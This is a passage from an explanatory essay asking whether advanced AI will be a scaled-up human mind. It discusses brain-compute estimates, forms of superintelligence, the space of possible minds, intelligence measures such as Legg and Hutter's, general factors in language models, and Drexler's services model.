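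Patel objected that people differ enormously in what they can understand. By his figures, more than a fifth of American adults can't do basic tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they could in principle, but that they lack a certain culture and enough reason to acquire it. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel then brought up identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to a shared trait that no researcher has thought to control for.

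That seems a stretch, but Deutsch's position has a bigger problem even if he is right about the twins. If a quantum physicist and a person who can't read a licence count as the same kind of thinker, then an AGI could be as far above the physicist as the physicist is above that person and still count as the same kind of thinker. Calling the difference "only" software doesn't make it small. Technology may one day give human brains as much speed and memory as an AGI, but people would be at a disadvantage until then.

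Deutsch also rejects part of the popular picture. He accepts a strong form of the agency claim, since he expects AGIs to enjoy chess or refuse to play it, and thinks they should have human rights. But he denies that more data and compute will turn present systems into such beings. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk, Deutsch and Siskin say, "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." Deutsch argues that developers improve an AI by training it towards a fixed, testable objective, which narrows the range of ideas it can consider, whereas an AGI must be free to consider anything, including dropping the objective.

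Deutsch's 2019 essay illustrates this with chess engines, and some of it is now out of date. Language models also learn from testable objectives, and OpenAI has since used AI to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. Deutsch could reply that a checkable proof is the sort of fixed goal he had in mind. But the systems that produced these proofs can do a far wider range of tasks than a chess engine, and they gained that range through the kind of training he expected to narrow them.

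### How much calculation a brain does

Speed and memory can be measured in machines, so several people have tried to estimate how much of each a brain has. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, does work equivalent to about 10⁹ calculations a second, and he scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar reasoning to get 10¹⁴ from a model of how people locate sounds and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, but he allowed up to 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality.

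Another common method counts signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with perhaps 10⁴ connections each. If each neuron fires about once a second, and representing a signal's arrival at one connection takes one arithmetic operation, the total is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Every number in that calculation is uncertain, especially the number of operations needed per signal.

The most careful review is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. One reason for that upper figure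 is that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most about 10²² bits a second.

Carlsmith says these are estimates of how much computing power would be *enough*. In his analogy, you want to build a brick bridge over a river, and the only existing bridge there is made of steel. You could work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and be fairly confident that this many would suffice. You wouldn't learn whether brick bridges stand up in the same way as steel ones, or whether fewer bricks would do. Similarly, 10¹⁵ is an estimate of the computing power sufficient to produce the brain's outputs from its inputs, by whatever method works.

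Estimates of the computing power needed rise steeply if the machine also has to work like a brain. Carlsmith cites estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that run from 10¹⁵ operations a second for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus seemed to fall between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. There are also obstacles besides computing power. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

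### A human lifetime in operations

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his figures in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI. One of her reference points was the total computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), that is 10²⁴ operations.

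Developers passed that number some time ago. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 (released in 2023) and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 (released in 2025). The table shows these training runs in human lifetimes under different assumptions about the brain.

| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 10⁹ seconds | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
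|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 lifetimes | 50,000 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 lifetimes | 500 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | a fifth of a lifetime | 5 lifetimes |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/50,000 of a lifetime | 1/2,000 of a lifetime |

If the 10¹⁵ row is right, the simplest form of the scaled-up-human view is hard to defend. GPT-4 had twenty lifetimes' worth of calculation and far more text than anyone could read. A human mind with those resources should have surpassed any educated adult in every area, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 27% on their scale, where 100% is a well-educated adult. On this row's estimate, GPT-4 learned much less from each operation than we do, at least in the areas where it scored badly, so it was not a human mind with more data and compute.

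But if the bottom row is right, even Grok 4 had only a tiny fraction of a person's compute, and it is remarkable that it can do anything. Carlsmith thought figures that high were unlikely but not absurd. The comparison therefore can't show whether models have overtaken people in compute.

A newborn's brain isn't a network of random parameters, because evolution has already shaped it. The lifetime figure leaves this out, and better neuroscience wouldn't fix the omission. Cotra, who gave the lifetime figure little weight, estimated that the whole of evolution took about 10⁴¹ operations, 10¹⁷ times as many as a lifetime. Counting operations can't show whether a training run resembles a childhood, the evolution of a species, or a bit of both, because that depends on how these processes work.

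The estimates are more useful for working out how much hardware it would take to *run* a mind. According to Carlsmith, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do 10¹⁴ operations a second. The best single chips now do around 10¹⁵. If his best guess is right, and someone had software as good as the brain's, a modest data centre could do enough operations per second to run thousands of human-level minds, or a smaller number of very fast ones. The chips would also need enough memory and fast enough data transfer, and he warns that data transfer is often the bottleneck.

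### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is an emulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Such speeds are not obviously impossible, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance is far beyond that of any person or organisation today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps in the way humans are smarter than other animals.

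If engineers could speed up and copy ordinary human minds, those minds would be enough for speed and collective superintelligence, but quality superintelligence requires a smarter kind of mind. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others, so a machine that started as a sped-up human mind might not remain one.

Some writers doubt that speed alone would make a mind much more capable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Presumably it wouldn't, although Vinge allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better. By analogy, a very fast human mind might fail to see in a thousand years what a better mind would see at once.

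Deutsch would agree about the dog. In the interview, Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, and suggested that this showed a little creativity. Deutsch thought it came from a very sophisticated inherited program, which could cope with new surroundings but could never tell a story. He supposed that an ape's brain could hold a human mind if someone rewired its neurons in enough detail. He thought there was a single threshold, which humans have crossed and dogs haven't, whereas Vinge's analogy works only if there is another above us.

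Nobody has the evidence to settle this, because we know of only one species that has crossed such a threshold. The dog example shows that speed isn't enough for every mind. But in the past thousand years humans have produced a great deal that nobody could have understood at the start, which dogs would not do in any number of years. So a much faster human civilisation would probably be superintelligent by any ordinary standard, even if some ideas remained out of its reach.

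### Advantages that grow with compute

Genewein and colleagues don't assume that AGI will think like a person. They ask what happens to a machine of roughly human ability when it gets more compute, and they list six advantages that it would have over biological minds:

- It can take in and put out information faster. Today's language models can already read several books in seconds.
- It can think faster, either by speeding up each step or by doing more steps in parallel.
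- It can have a much larger working memory and memorise much more.
- It can move from one computer to another, perhaps while it is running.
- It can make exact copies of itself, including everything it remembers, and can pause, restart or restore them from a backup.
- It can share experience directly. Copies of the same system can even pool the adjustments that learning makes to their parameters.

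Faster reading, faster thought and a bigger memory extend abilities that people already have, but exact copying and pooled learning would be new to us. Two people can tell each other what they have learned, but one can't gain the other's skill at the piano without practising. Half of the list therefore fits the idea of a larger human mind, while the rest describes abilities that would make human life very strange if we had them.

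Copying matters so much because Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against tens of thousands of experts, and also expect the machine to finish at least ten times faster. They set the bar this high partly to avoid having to decide whether a million copies of a system are one mind or many. A collective of machines could therefore qualify even if no single member was much cleverer than a person. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of a system for each one they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

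A billion copies of one scientist might be less useful than a scientific community, because human groups benefit from having members who know different things and make different mistakes. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how much a group of near-identical systems gains from its size. Some work also depends on physical processes that more minds can't speed up, such as the growth of a bacterial culture.

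The same advantages might produce minds that are not very human. Genewein and colleagues expect these advantages to put AI systems under "potentially quite alien" evolutionary pressures, and they say it is unclear what societies of superintelligences would look like. Such a society might be a collective of nearly identical members that share everything they know, like the Borg of *Star Trek*, or a market of highly diverse specialists. It might also be a virtual world in which death has almost no consequences because a perfect backup is always available.

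Having more of a resource, such as bandwidth, can also change how a mind works. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues report, points out that people can take in and express very little information compared with what their brains process. This forces us to build rich models of the world and of each other, and to communicate in abstractions. A machine that can exchange information almost without limit may never need such abstractions, or may form quite different ones, because it would lack one of the pressures that shaped human thought. Training on human text works against this by giving models our abstractions.

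That inheritance could also be a limit. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed an "abstraction barrier", meaning that systems that learn mainly from human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but unable to find new ones in raw data. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward. They think it very unlikely that it would reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, such a system might be superhuman only in speed and memory, and the scaled-up-human view would be close to the truth, but as a description of AI's limits. This is a thought experiment, however, and people before Newton didn't reach general relativity either. Humans needed centuries of observation as well as thought to get there, so a fair test would have to let the model do experiments.

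### If a machine does share our methods

Nobody knows in much detail what makes people capable, but a future human-level AI will either share most of it or not. There are cases in between, but both possibilities have uncomfortable consequences.

If an AI used human methods of thought without human limits, it could probably improve very quickly. A person can keep only a few ideas in mind at a time, and useful thoughts often come from a chance combination of two ideas. If engineers could make room for many more ideas at once, the number of possible pairs would grow faster than the number of ideas, since ten ideas make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Ten thousand copies of the AI could acquire overnight a habit of thought that one mathematician spent years developing alone. A single mind could also work on problems that take longer than a human life and learn from how its early choices turned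 out, which no scientist has been able to do.

If the AI doesn't share the sources of human ability, its improvement might be slower or harder to predict, but people would have trouble understanding it. We understand each other largely by using our own minds as models. I know roughly what you'll do with a coffee cup because it means much the same to me. We could predict a mind whose concepts fit together differently only from its past behaviour, which might be a poor guide once it started doing something new. It would then be hard to make sure such a machine was trying to do what people wanted.

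This dilemma gives no reason to think that AI will be human-like, but it does show that a human-like AI wouldn't necessarily be reassuring, because the likeness would itself be a reason to expect fast growth. The weakest step in the argument is from more ideas to better ones. Most of those 4,950 pairs would be worthless, and a mind with room for them all would still have to find the good ones. Human organisations have the same problem, and hiring a hundred times more people doesn't make them a hundred times more inventive.

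A machine mind that began as a human mind might not stay familiar. If a person became able to hold a thousand ideas at once, live for centuries and merge with her own copies, her friends might soon be unable to predict her by asking what they would do in her place.

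## Arguments that minds vary too widely for one scale

Deutsch believed that a single threshold separates people from animals, and that any thinking machine would have to cross it too. Other philosophers and computer scientists begin their arguments with the variety of minds that could exist. They suspect that people picture advanced AI as a larger human mind mainly from having met so few other kinds of mind.

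### A space instead of a line

The phrase "the space of possible minds" goes back to a 1984 paper by the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman, which the science writer Philip Ball describes in *The Book of Minds* (2022). Sloman observed that there is more than one sort of mind. Adults differ from infants, people differ from chimpanzees and mice, and all of them differ from machines. Even two identical computers behave differently when they run different programs. Sloman expected the space of minds to be full of gaps, with "not two but many extremes". He rejected both a single boundary between things with minds and things without, and a smooth spectrum from less mind to more.

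Roman Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) summarises the research Sloman proposed. Researchers would first survey what different minds can do, then explain the differences by their underlying mechanisms. In later papers, Sloman paired the space of designs with a space of niches, or sets of requirements a design might have to meet. A design that suits one niche may do badly in another, so comparing two designs usually reveals trade-offs rather than showing that one is better overall.

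The scientist Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, described a space in which every conceivable ability has its own axis. Each person, animal or machine is a point in that space, and its position shows how strong it is at each ability. These points have no natural order, just as Edinburgh, London and Cardiff have no order on a map until someone chooses a direction, such as north. People who claim that all minds fit on one scale therefore have to show that one direction through the space matters more than the rest.

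In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the roboticist Murray Shanahan (2018) describes a range of possible minds that includes those of extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that someone might build. He suggests that a machine could have some of the features that occur together in people without having the others. It might, for example, be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer.

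In an earlier essay, *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) tried to describe a mind that is more than a scaled-up human. He reserves the label AI+ for a mind that nobody could get just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. His candidate is a mind without our habit of dividing the world into a private inner self and everything outside it. He blames this habit for the puzzles about consciousness that philosophers never settle, and he thinks a bigger or faster brain with the same habit wouldn't settle them either. However, he builds his example from Wittgenstein and Buddhist philosophy, which are human sources, and he allows that an exceptional person might also lose the habit. Describing a truly foreign mind seems very hard, which helps explain why so few people try.

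### How much the size of the space proves

The best-known map of possible minds is in Read the Sequences' *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. On this map, all humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ very much in their basic design. The dot is surrounded by a region of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than us but are still people in some sense. The next region out contains posthuman minds, which transhumans might grow into. The rest of the map is minds in general, including most possible AIs. Yudkowsky says that two AI designs might have less in common than you have with a petunia, whose cells at least share some molecular machinery with yours. He considers "What will AIs do?" a trick question because "AI" covers nearly everything outside the dot.

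He supports this by counting the possible minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion of them, so a claim about all minds has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind has some property has that many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, but says this leaves room for claims about what *most* minds are like.

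The number of possible minds is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent machine must be kind, or that every one must be hostile. But this argument treats each design as independent of the others, and designs can share a property for a common reason. Every even number is divisible by two, for example, even though there are infinitely many of them. If Deutsch were right that all explanation comes from guesswork and criticism, then every mind that explains things would work that way, however many there were.

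A huge number of minds can also have little variety. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking one and repeatedly changing its favourite number from N to N+1. In a second proof, he makes each mind wait a nanosecond longer between steps than the one before. Both proofs are valid if one accepts his definition of a mind, but the minds in the first differ only in a trivial preference. Those in the second differ only in speed, so they would all fit on a single scale from slow to fast.

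### Which minds people will build

The minds that engineers build depend on what the engineers start from and what they select for, so they aren't a random sample of all possible minds. Similarly, almost all of the roughly 10¹⁴¹ possible strings of a hundred letters are gibberish, but the next message you receive will probably be readable.

In the blog post *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Evolution optimised animals to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, to reproduce and to deal with friends and rivals. Developers optimise a language model first to imitate human text, then to collect rewards on sets of problems, and increasingly to please the average user. Karpathy uses this difference to explain why models have uneven abilities. An animal that fails at any one of many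 tasks may die, so evolution pushes towards all-round competence, but a model faces no comparable penalty for miscounting the letters in a word.

He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with an intelligence that isn't an animal's, but says the contact is muddled because the models are trained on so much that humans made. This is the best reply to the argument from size. Text records human concepts, arguments, jokes and mistakes, so training on it may produce models quite near the dot that represents human minds in the space of possible minds.

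It is hard to say how close training on human text brings an AI to a human mind. Text records what people wrote, not the steps by which their brains produced it, and many different programs could produce the same sentences. Millions of people also wrote the training text. A program that predicts all of it has to continue a legal contract, a sonnet and a list of chess moves, which no single person does well. So even perfect imitation of human writing would not amount to a copy of a human mind.

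In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) describes the behaviour of language models as very human-like on the surface and "radically exotic" underneath. He points out that a model picks each token partly by chance, so every point in a conversation has a tree of possible continuations, and a user can go back and explore another branch.

A later paper, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025), adds the example of time. An operator could pause a model between two tokens for a year, and the rest of the reply would be the same. Nobody could pause a child who is about to catch a ball, because the ball would keep moving. Shanahan plots minds on a diagram with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. He says models are more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, which have bodies and share our biological heritage. He admits the diagram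 is only a rhetorical device. His argument covers only chatbots of early 2024 without tools, images or memory between conversations, and he expects such additions to narrow some of the gaps.

However, a chatbot can discuss tennis and an octopus cannot. Which of them is nearer to us depends on how much conversation counts compared with having a body, so judging distance also requires choosing a direction along which to compare minds. The space of possible minds makes it risky to assume that AI will be human-like, but it doesn't show how human-like existing systems are.

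### Three complaints about "human level"

The most careful argument against the one-scale claim is in a 2026 paper by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider. They reject what they call the linear model, in which AI starts out narrow, reaches human level and continues to superintelligence. They first object to the human-level stage.

They argue that human level is a shifting standard because people revise it whenever machines reach it. People once saw chess as a peak of human intellect, but after computers mastered it, they decided that it didn't take general intelligence.

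The idea of overall intelligence is also vague. To give a system an overall score, someone would have to divide all thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, measure the system on each and combine the results. If one way of doing this gives a score of 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different score.

Finally, they find it unprincipled to define general intelligence by the human pattern of strengths. People learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic, hold very little in working memory and quickly forget what they have learned. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard.

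The first complaint seems the weakest, because people may move a standard when they have learned something, not only to avoid admitting defeat. It was reasonable to think that playing chess well required broad intelligence until computers did it without any. The other two complaints would be much weaker if scientists found one quantity that drives performance on every kind of task, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. Making out objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated processing, but they see no reason to think that it belongs with solving verbal puzzles, except in a category that we have invented.

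One proposal defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can do this across more goals and environments, but no mind is general without limit. Nearly all human plans would fail at the bottom of the sea or inside a star. Judging other minds by our favourite tasks is a mistake, as it would be for a dolphin to judge us by our echolocation. Because there are so many possible goals and environments, and nobody has a definitive way to list and weigh them, any single score leaves out most of the information about what a mind can do.

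Instead of ranking intelligences, they call an intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it resembles ours and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. They choose these words because the words make it clear that the comparison depends on who is speaking. Dogs are more familiar to most of us than octopuses are, and a city-dweller may find a hunter-gatherer's way of thinking less familiar than a neighbour's. They consider AI the strangest intelligence that people have met so far, and expect it to keep combining superhuman abilities with surprising gaps.

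Following Schneider, Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that people who wait for a machine that acts just like a person, as a warning that superintelligence is next, may never see one. A system could become extremely capable while still failing at things that any adult can do. They add that this would be true even if there were a single scale. In their analogy, a climber has to pass the three-quarter mark on the way to a summit but can take a different path from everybody else, though they think the mountain has no well-defined summit.

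A very strange machine could still outdo us at everything we care about. The forecast that machines will keep some deficits rests on the difference in architecture. That difference is a reason to expect uneven abilities, but it doesn't show that every weak spot will stay below human level. If a system's worst ability improves past the human average, its abilities may be as uneven as before, but the average person would no longer be ahead at anything.

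### Kelly's squirrels

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a bolder version of this argument some years earlier in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a gorilla, an octopus, a squirrel and a parrot, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which biologists have replaced with a branching tree in which all living species have been evolving for the same length of time. He concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

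That conclusion goes too far. Cheetahs are faster than snails, even though both have been evolving for equally long. If a machine beat people at every task anyone could think of, it would be natural to call it "smarter than humans", and most people would understand what that meant.

Kelly thinks this can't happen, because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once. He points out that machines as a group surpass human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. Designs with equal resources do face this trade-off. For example, a Swiss army knife makes a poor saw. But a designer with more resources can improve several dimensions together, as a large toolbox can hold both a better saw and a better screwdriver than the knife has. Proponents of scaling expect AI to have more resources, so the trade-off doesn't refute their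 view.

Kelly also lists about two dozen kinds of mind that might exceed ours in some way. The first, which he calls the easiest to imagine, is a human mind that just answers faster. Others include a dim mind with an enormous memory, a hive of smart minds that doesn't know it is a hive, and a mind that can imagine a greater mind but not make one. He regards the scaled-up human mind as one of a great many possible minds.

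### What different weights do

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Three systems take tests on three types of task, each marked out of 100.

| System | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, type 1 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 63.3 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 70 | 65 | 63.75 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 87.5 |

B is ahead of A when all the types count equally, but A takes the lead once type 1 counts about 17% more than each of the others. No measurement of A or B could determine which weights are correct. A patient choosing between two doctors might care mostly about type 1, and an employer might refuse to hire anyone who scores 20 at anything.

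System C beats both of the others on every type of task, so it ranks first however the tasks are weighted. Even without a natural weighting, then, there is a partial ranking, in which some minds are clearly above others and many pairs have no order. Fears and hopes about superintelligence require only a machine that beats us as C beats A and B, at least on the tasks that matter for running the world. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this and still deny that A and B have a true order.

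### A measure that covers every task

A complete ranking would require a rule for weighting every possible task that was not chosen to suit humans. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed such a rule in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They based their definition of intelligence on what psychologists' definitions had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it in nearly the same way, but the two sides disagree about whether there is a principled way to weight the environments.

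In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Playing chess can be an environment, with a reward for winning, and so can predicting the weather. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule that determines its next action from everything that has happened so far.
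- μ is an environment, and Σ means that the formula adds up a term for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

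Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a single number without referring to humans. It also doesn't specify how the agent works inside, since they regard intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, possibly including some that people lack. If the formula works, it provides the measure that the one-scale claim needs.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The justification does look doubtful, because even if simple explanations are usually better, it isn't obvious that success in simple environments shows more intelligence than success in complicated ones.

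The measure is also hard to turn into a practical test because no program can calculate K exactly for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that one can only approach the true score in the limit. A high score may also be little help on Earth. The theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns readers not to ride in a car that it drives. A system that already knows about roads would drive better, though it would do worse in nearly every other environment.

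### The choice of reference machine

The most serious difficulty is in the definition of K. A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory's terms, on which universal Turing machine runs it. Chess is a very simple environment in a language with a built-in command for it, but takes many lines to write in most languages.

The choice of universal machine hardly matters for some purposes. Any universal machine can simulate another with a program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity, K, by at most a constant. A system that only predicts a sequence of symbols makes a limited number of extra mistakes if the machine is badly chosen, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent that acts has no such protection, because it sees only the results of its own actions. If its starting assumptions give it a strong enough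 reason to avoid some action, it may never find out that the action was harmless.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly the choice of universal machine can distort an intelligence score. Suppose an agent always presses the left button, and an environment gives it full reward until it does anything else, then no reward ever again. One can construct a universal machine that gives nearly all the weight to this environment. Measured with that machine, the agent is close to perfectly intelligent, while an agent that pressed the right button first would score almost nothing, however clever it was.

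Leike and Hutter prove more generally that, with a suitable choice of machine, any policy a computer can carry out scores as close to the maximum as one likes, and AIXI can score as close to the minimum as one likes. They conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter had invented AIXI and helped to invent the measure.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call one of them unnatural. Sensible machines might all give broadly similar results, but someone would have to define "sensible", and researchers looking for a natural choice of machine had not found one by the time of the paper. So the best-developed attempt at an unbiased weighting leaves several composites and no neutral way to choose between them, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel said such attempts would.

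System C won because it was ahead on every type of task. Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent is at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in some. This is because for any behaviour, however stupid, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else. Even the partial ranking that needs no weights is therefore impossible unless someone first decides which tasks to include.

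In practice, people care about how well a mind does at tasks in medicine, engineering, persuasion and war, not in a world that rewards it for pressing one button forever. One mind may well be better than the others at all of these tasks. The theorem refutes the idea that minds can be ranked by intelligence independently of anyone's interests, but it gives people no reason to worry less about being outclassed at the tasks they care about.

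### When scores rise and fall together

In practice, the weights matter more when a system's scores are more uneven across tasks. Suppose two systems are tested on ten types of task, each is equally likely to lead on any type, and the results are unrelated. One system will lead on all ten in only 1 out of 512 comparisons. If systems that do well on one type tend to do well on the others, one system will lead on all ten much more often, and most weightings will rank the systems in about the same order.

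In people, different mental abilities tend to rise and fall together. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He called the shared part of their scores *g*, for general intelligence. In a typical varied set of tests, *g* accounts for a little under half of the variation in people's scores. Other psychologists preferred a list of separate abilities. Louis Thurstone proposed seven, J. P. Guilford proposed at least 120, and Howard Gardner described several "intelligences", including a musical one. *Universal Intelligence* favours a compromise that many psychologists accept, with *g* at the top of a hierarchy and more specialised abilities below. John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of test results for a 1993 book and found this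 pattern throughout.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner for the claim that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, but for the skills that mental tests cover, most of the evidence is against him. They make a stronger point when they say that correlations found in one species don't automatically hold in another kind of mind.

Researchers have looked for a similar factor in language models. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores correlated positively, and a general factor fitted them well. Larger models scored higher on the factor, with diminishing returns. A year earlier, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the results better than one. They called these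 reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

Both results suggest that a language model's scores on old text-based tests predict a good deal about its performance on a new one. This supports a limited version of the one-scale claim, one that covers only language models and the usual kinds of task. But models differ greatly in size and amount of training, and this alone could produce a general factor. In a group of children aged four to sixteen, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size because both increase with age. Many models were also built from the same few base models, so 591 models provide far fewer than 591 independent cases.

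A general factor doesn't show that a single ability lies behind the scores, either. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a general factor can appear simply because tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities. Suppose the mind has a hundred small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on fifty at random. Two tests will then share about twenty-five, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A statistician would find a strong general factor although no general ability exists. So a factor in people and a similar factor in models could have entirely different causes, and finding both gives little support to the mechanism claim.

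A factor found within one group also can't place an outsider on the same scale. People who are quick at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone and has no vocabulary. For the same reason, an IQ score is much less informative about a machine than about a person. A person's score on a few puzzles is informative because, among people, such scores correlate with much else.

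### Scoring machines by human faculties

Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their 2025 definition of AGI by testing many abilities instead of inferring them from a few. They take their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the most widely used version of the hierarchy that Carroll found. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes at most 10% of the total score, so a machine can't make up for a missing ability by being superhuman at another.

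Psychologists identified these ten by studying how people differ, and machines may differ in other ways. GPT-5's combination of full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories would be very unusual in a person, though not impossible. After surgeons removed parts of his brain in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but his IQ was still above average.

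The equal weights are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can mislead, since a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storing memories would in effect have amnesia. An employer might find it less useful than a system with a lower total and no such gap.

In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, the score measures how far a machine covers the abilities of a familiar mind. This is useful for judging a machine meant to do human jobs, but less useful for comparing minds in general, because a machine would get no points for an ability that no human has.

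## Arguments about what kind of agent an advanced AI would be

A machine could score 100% on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues designed without wanting anything. The agency claim, by contrast, is that an advanced AI will have a single self, lasting goals and an urge to survive. It is easy to assume that these traits come with intelligence, because every highly intelligent being we know has them.

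### Services instead of an agent

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, calls this assumption "unconditional anthropomorphism". He accepts that an AI could resemble an animal, but doesn't accept that every sufficiently capable problem-solver must. Like Karpathy, he starts from how evolution shaped animals. Their ancestors each had one body, one point of view and one course of action at a time, and had to struggle to stay alive. AI systems have no such history, so developers can choose whether to make them like animals in these ways.

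In a talk titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) argued that people should base their ideas about superintelligence on existing AI systems. Early writers had only rudimentary AI to study, so they extrapolated from human thinking. In a report the following year, he described advanced AI as a large collection of services. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and computing power, then delivers the result. To design a bridge, for example, one service might propose twenty designs, others might look for faults and estimate costs, and a person would choose. No part of the system would continue to pursue the bridge as a goal afterwards. Some services would develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research, as Good expected, without any single machine improving itself.

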